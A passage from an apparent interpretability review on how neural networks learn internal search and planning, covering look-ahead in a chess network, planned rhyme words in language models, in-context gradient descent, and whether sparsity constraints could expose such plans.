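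The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct first move. In one middle layer, doing this at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

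One attention head often carried information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting this single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. To predict where the future move would land, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that scores each square $y$ by comparing its activations with those at $t$, the first move's landing square:

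$$s(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_t) + c$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Since it multiplies activations from two squares, its success doesn't show that a single neuron or a linear probe would be enough.

The network appears to store some of the rules for predicting results in its attention heads. In 78 of its 360 heads, the attention pattern resembled the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the future square, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. These heads probably have simpler uses too.

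Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles, each with two good first moves. Disrupting the square of a future move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that future moves in both lines affect the choice, though Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz also found weak signs of information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

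The network's final move can also contradict its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Future moves still affected the network in much the same way as in puzzles it solved. In 63% of these cases, the correct move was still favoured after the last attention layer, so the last feedforward layer must have overridden it.

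The network seemed biased toward safe moves, since steering its activations against safety-related concepts recovered 72% of the puzzles. In 97% of them, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning was higher for the correct move than for the chosen one. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move. Predicting what a searching network will do also requires finding whatever can override the search.

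### Planned words in language models

A language model has far more possible next words than Sokoban has directions, so each candidate is rare. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model started the second line. They affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

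The researchers found these features among the 30 million in a cross-layer transcoder. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. In the couplet about the rabbit, the edit worked only when made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have missed the plan, since it can replace several steps with a direct link.

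The "green" feature also responds to the word in ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, similarly found that planning features in the Qwen-3 models seemed to represent just the planned word. A list of such a model's features might therefore contain no feature for planning. The planning consists of an ordinary word feature becoming active early and influencing the text that leads up to the word.

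Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Removing the planning features hurt performance almost only when the answer was "an", and making them five times as active corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. Since "a" is usually right, defaulting to it works in most cases, and planning matters mainly when the answer is "an". This reduces planning's average effect on the loss, which makes it less likely to get dedicated dimensions.

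The same models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and they did better on larger models. But replacing those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them.

Another study, *What's the plan?* (2026), found that steering could change the later rhyme in many models. The two results may be compatible, because an artificially strong signal can influence later layers even if they normally ignore the location being steered. A successful probe is even weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning.

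These open models have at most 32 billion parameters. Planning increased with size, so larger models may well plan more, but the results don't show how they would store the plans.

### Gradient descent without a list of options

A network can also optimize something without generating separate candidates. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can learn to run a form of gradient descent on examples in their input. The simplest version needs only an attention head without a softmax.

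Suppose the input contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a weight of zero, gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$ after one step, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction is then

$$wx = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

An attention head computes the same sum if the query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, $w$ is 2, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. Repeating the update in later layers would give further steps of gradient descent.

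No activation in this calculation needs to represent the squared error. The objective is implicit in the form of the update, and the loop is the sequence of layers. A probe for candidate answers or their values could therefore find nothing, even though the network is reducing an error. We could also describe the same head as averaging known answers, weighted by similarity, without mentioning optimization. The calculation doesn't fit the definition of search as generating and comparing plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that it does not amount to agentic behaviour.

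### Why the known examples are probably unusual

Researchers are most likely to find a learned search process when its parts are readable, so some bias toward readable searches among the known examples is almost unavoidable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all learned searches are readable and half are spread out, and that current methods find 80% of the readable ones and 5% of the spread-out ones. About 94% of the known examples would then be readable.

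In their chess experiments, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that their network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually capturing a sacrificed piece. Cruz later found that the prominent attention head mattered most in this kind of puzzle. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

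Other methods also limit which cases researchers can find. A linear probe can only detect a plan in terms the researcher has thought of, such as the direction a box will move. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their examples "a biased sample". The known cases therefore show that networks can learn to look ahead and plan, but they are poor evidence of how most networks would store a search.

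### What constraints might expose or displace

Constraints on neurons would probably help most with interpreting the current state and common candidates. In the chess models of Yang and colleagues, for example, sparse experts made individual neurons better detectors of pieces on particular squares. Rare candidates would still share neurons unless the layer was wide enough. If only eight neurons per layer could be active, a search over 20 options would have to use at least three layers, represent several options with one neuron, or store some options elsewhere.

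An evaluation could be harder than a goal to keep visible in individual neurons, because activity penalties are largest for features that are nearly always active. An evaluation with an average strength of 0.5 on 90% of inputs adds $0.45\lambda$ to an L1 penalty, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. A goal with the same strength on one input in 10,000 adds $0.00005\lambda$. If the evaluation is useful enough, the network may keep it in a neuron anyway. Otherwise, the penalty favors moving the comparison into attention or timing, as with route length in Sokoban.

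Limits on neuron activity don't act directly on rules stored in weights. Sparse weights could make those rules easier to read, especially when each result depends on only a few things, as in Sokoban. Constraints on feedforward neurons alone would miss the chess network's attention heads. The search loop may be the hardest part to recognize in any transformer, because each layer can perform a different step.

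Sokoban would be a good test of these predictions, because researchers already know what a network's plan looks like in that game. They could train networks with fewer channels, or with a penalty on activity, until the networks solved as many levels as the original. If "left" and "right" then shared a channel, the original probably used separate channels because it had spare room. If clearing the readable plan channels did less damage than in the original, but edits to a plan decoded from all the activations still redirected the network, the constraint would have moved part of the planning out of the readable channels.
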